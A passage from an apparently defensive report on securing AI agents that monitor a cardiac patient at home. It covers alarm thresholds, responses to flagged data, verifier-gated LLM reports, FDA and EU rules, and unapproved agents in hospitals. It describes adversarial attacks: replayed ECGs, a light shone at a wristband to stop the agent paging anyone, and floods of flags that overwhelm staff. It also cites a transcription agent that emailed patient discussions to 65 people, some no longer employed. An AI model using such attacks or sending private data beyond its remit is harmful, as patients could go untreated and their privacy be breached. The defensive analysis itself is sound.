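A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several flagged windows in a row. If false flags were independent, requiring three would reduce 86 false alarms a day to one every four months. In practice they cluster, because a loose electrode or a brisk walk affects many windows in a row. If each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the same rule still produces about 11 false alarms a day.

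The rule also delays every real alarm from 10 seconds to at least 30 and misses any attack that ends sooner. It would never catch Ugwuabonyi and Perkins's replays, which lasted about two seconds and could still silence an alarm. Requiring three flags out of five windows would tolerate some missed flags. If the check flags each manipulated window with 90% probability, independently of the others, a 50-second attack produces three flags in a row 87% of the time and three out of five 99% of the time. But the looser rule raises about six times as many false alarms if false flags are also independent.

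Setting a threshold for each patient addresses a different cause of false alarms. During atrial fibrillation, some of the home patient's heartbeats produce no pulse at her wrist, so a threshold designed for a regular heartbeat would constantly trigger false alarms. A personal threshold can allow for these missing pulses, but a forgery within the same tolerance can then go undetected.

Personal thresholds take time to set. A thousand calibration windows amount to less than three hours of recording, but those hours may not include sleep, exercise or an episode of arrhythmia. Until the recordings cover all of these, the hospital has to use a general threshold or accept more false alarms.

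### What to do with a flag

Since a flag doesn't identify the false input, the hospital has to choose among several responses.

| Response | What it achieves | What it costs | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Rules out brief faults, such as movement | At least ten more seconds | By continuing the interference |
| Use another sensor | Helps to identify the false channel | Extra equipment, and often a visit | By altering that sensor too |
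| Withhold the action | Prevents harm from false data while someone checks | A delay in treatment she may need | By causing flags to block her treatment |
| Call a clinician | Lets a person examine or question the patient | Staff time | By causing so many flags that staff ignore them |

The software should try the least demanding response first. It repeats the measurement, then asks the patient to use a separate sensor if she has one, and then calls the nurse. It should withhold an action only if it also calls the nurse, since otherwise nobody resolves the conflict.

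Blocking flagged data can do harm in an emergency. If the patient goes into ventricular fibrillation, her ECG shows rapid, chaotic waves while her pulse disappears. A check that compares the ECG rate with the pulse rate would flag a mismatch, and an agent that discarded flagged data would page nobody while she was dying. An attacker could exploit the same rule without forging convincing data, because shining a light at the wristband could be enough to create a mismatch and stop the agent from paging anyone.

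A flag should be able to hold back a drug order but never a call for help. The FDA recommends that manufacturers weigh benefits and risks before a device changes its normal function during a security event, and that critical functions keep working even when an attacker has compromised part of the device. The emergency route should only be able to summon people, because if a suspected cardiac arrest bypassed every check, an attacker could forge one to get a drug order through.

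Withholding a disputed drug change isn't always the cautious choice either. Waiting leaves the patient at risk of a stroke if the agent has proposed starting a blood thinner, and prolongs bleeding if it has proposed stopping one because the patient is bleeding. Clinicians therefore have to decide in advance, for each type of action, what happens during a dispute and how soon someone must settle it.

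An attacker could also overwhelm the nurse by triggering flags for many patients at once. The FDA asks manufacturers to analyse attacks that could harm several patients, and gives the example of bedside monitors all restarting at once when there are too few staff to watch every patient in person.

In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic argue that a clinician should approve high-impact actions and that hospitals should track how many alerts staff receive and how often they override them. These figures would help show whether approval still works as a safeguard. It probably doesn't if nurses dismiss nearly every flag within seconds.

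### Handing over a list instead of a label

Many doubtful ECGs will be genuine recordings that the classifier can't interpret confidently. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues give the clinician a short list of possible diagnoses to review instead of a single label (*Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*).

Their network assigns a probability to each of 23 ECG diagnoses. The software also finds the ten most similar ECGs in the training data and favours diagnoses that occur among them. A diagnosis goes on the list if its combined score passes a threshold. The team set the threshold on ECGs kept out of training, so that the lists leave out at most 10% of a patient's true findings on average. If *R* is the average share left out across *n* calibration ECGs, the threshold has to satisfy

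*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.10.

The added 1/(*n* + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the next list leaves out every true finding. With 2,000 calibration ECGs, *R* can be at most 9.955%.

On test ECGs, the lists contained 2.86 diagnoses on average, compared with 2.92 when the software did not use similar ECGs. They left out 10.2% of true findings, close to the target. A stricter target of 5% increased the average length to 4.17. In one example, using similar ECGs cut the list from seven diagnoses to five, which still included all four that the cardiologists had recorded.

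The miss rate for sick patients can exceed 10% even when the overall 10% target is met, because "normal" counts as one of the 23 diagnoses and applied to 44% of the test ECGs. If the lists left out "normal" for only 2% of those, they could leave out about 16% of the findings in the remaining ECGs and still meet the target. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that missing a heart attack matters more than missing a minor abnormality, and leave separate targets for each diagnosis to future work. They also used the same data to choose the threshold and the weight given to similar ECGs, which slightly weakens the guarantee.

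A small language model then rewrites the list as readable text. A fixed program, the verifier, rejects the text if it mentions a diagnosis outside the list or contains anything that looks like a measurement. After a second rejection, the clinician receives a plain report generated directly from the list. So the model can't add a diagnosis, as long as the verifier recognises every way of writing one. As Pham and colleagues describe it, the verifier doesn't check whether the text leaves out a diagnosis on the list, so a hospital should show the list as well. They don't report how often the verifier rejected a text.

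The method also ranks ECGs by credibility, placing highest those with a short list, strong support from similar ECGs and no recorded quality problem. Software could process the most credible ones and leave the rest to clinicians. The most credible ECGs had the fewest missed findings, but the quality information came from dataset annotations, which a live recording would not have.

The home patient's agent couldn't use this version, because the 23 diagnoses don't include atrial fibrillation and the ECGs came from twelve-lead hospital machines. It also doesn't defend against forgery, because a replayed normal recording could get a short list and a high credibility score.

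### Running times

The checks can be fast. AegisAgent, which Wang and colleagues built to protect models that interpret motion sensor data, added 78.6 milliseconds per query on a workstation with an RTX 3090 graphics card. If each patient's data produced one query every ten seconds, one card could serve about 127 patients. That estimate is probably optimistic for difficult cases, because AegisAgent can run several lines of reasoning on a model with nine billion parameters, and the card could generate only a few words in 78.6 milliseconds.

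The other published times come from different hardware and tasks, so only large differences between them are informative. A vote among 100 noisy copies and erase-and-check for one added block each took a fraction of a second, while either a full smoothing certificate or the redesigned hospital workflow could add many seconds. A few tenths of a second hardly matter for the home patient, because the cross-modal check has to wait ten seconds for each window and 30 seconds for three.

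The defences need continuing maintenance. Each time the designers change the ECG classifier, they have to recompute its certificates and recalibrate any threshold that uses its scores. If another company supplies the language model, that company could update it without the hospital knowing, and the update could change how often the text checks raise false alarms.

### What regulators ask for

In the US, the home patient's agent would probably count as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category, but only if it meets four conditions. One is that it must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). An agent that interprets ECGs fails this condition.

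Companies applying to sell a device that can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of software components. They also need processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA guidance of 3 February 2026 explains how to demonstrate this, and it applies to devices that contain AI. The agency recommends modelling likely threats, testing with malformed and unexpected inputs, and having testers try to break in. It also recommends continuing to test after release, for example once a year.

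These recommendations are not binding, and the listed tests don't include a mathematical certificate. A manufacturer could submit one as additional evidence, but the agency would also want to know about the phone, the server and the update system, which a certificate for the ECG classifier doesn't cover.

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 but has not finalized it. The agency had earlier listed the final version as a second-tier priority. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

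For agents, the FDA has so far published only a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), which is neither draft nor final guidance. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper assesses risk by the consequences of a wrong output and by what the software does, which can range from giving information to directing someone's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, or acting with full autonomy. The FDA suggests that it could require more evidence for higher-risk software. If it adopts this approach, an agent that can only page a nurse and propose drugs should need less evidence than one that issues prescriptions by itself, so strictly limiting an agent's actions might also make approval easier.

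Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need additional evaluation and oversight. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to updates to third-party models, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to make that trade in practice. Monitoring would also need to include deliberate tests, because a successful forgery may leave no visible error.

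In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial perturbations). The article sets no certified radius or maximum error rate and leaves the choice of method to the developer.

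These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, so it would probably apply to the home patient's agent.

Therefore, neither the FDA nor Article 15 requires a mathematical certificate. A manufacturer could try to satisfy both with well-documented tests alone.

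### Agents that nobody has approved

A hospital can apply these defences only to agents it knows about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials responsible for security and AI strategy in healthcare, in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. Agents were already in production at 28% of organisations, and another 44% were testing them.

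The survey was done for Imprivata, a digital security company that stands to gain if hospitals worry about unapproved agents. The 72% figure also covers AI tools in general and may include a doctor who uses a chatbot to draft a letter, so it doesn't show how many hospitals have unapproved agents acting on patient data.

Such a system can enter a hospital without anyone deciding to install it. In Ontario in 2024, an Otter transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. A filter for manipulated inputs would not have stopped the agent, because it was following its calendar and no input had been manipulated.

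An unapproved agent could also weaken the home patient's defences. If a clinician used one to summarise the outside clinic's letter and then signed the summary into the patient's record, the false claims would carry a trusted signature, and the provenance check would accept them. Imprivata's chief medical officer suggests giving agents credentials that work only for a specific task and time. This would limit what an agent can reach in the hospital's systems, but it wouldn't stop a clinician from pasting the letter into an outside tool.
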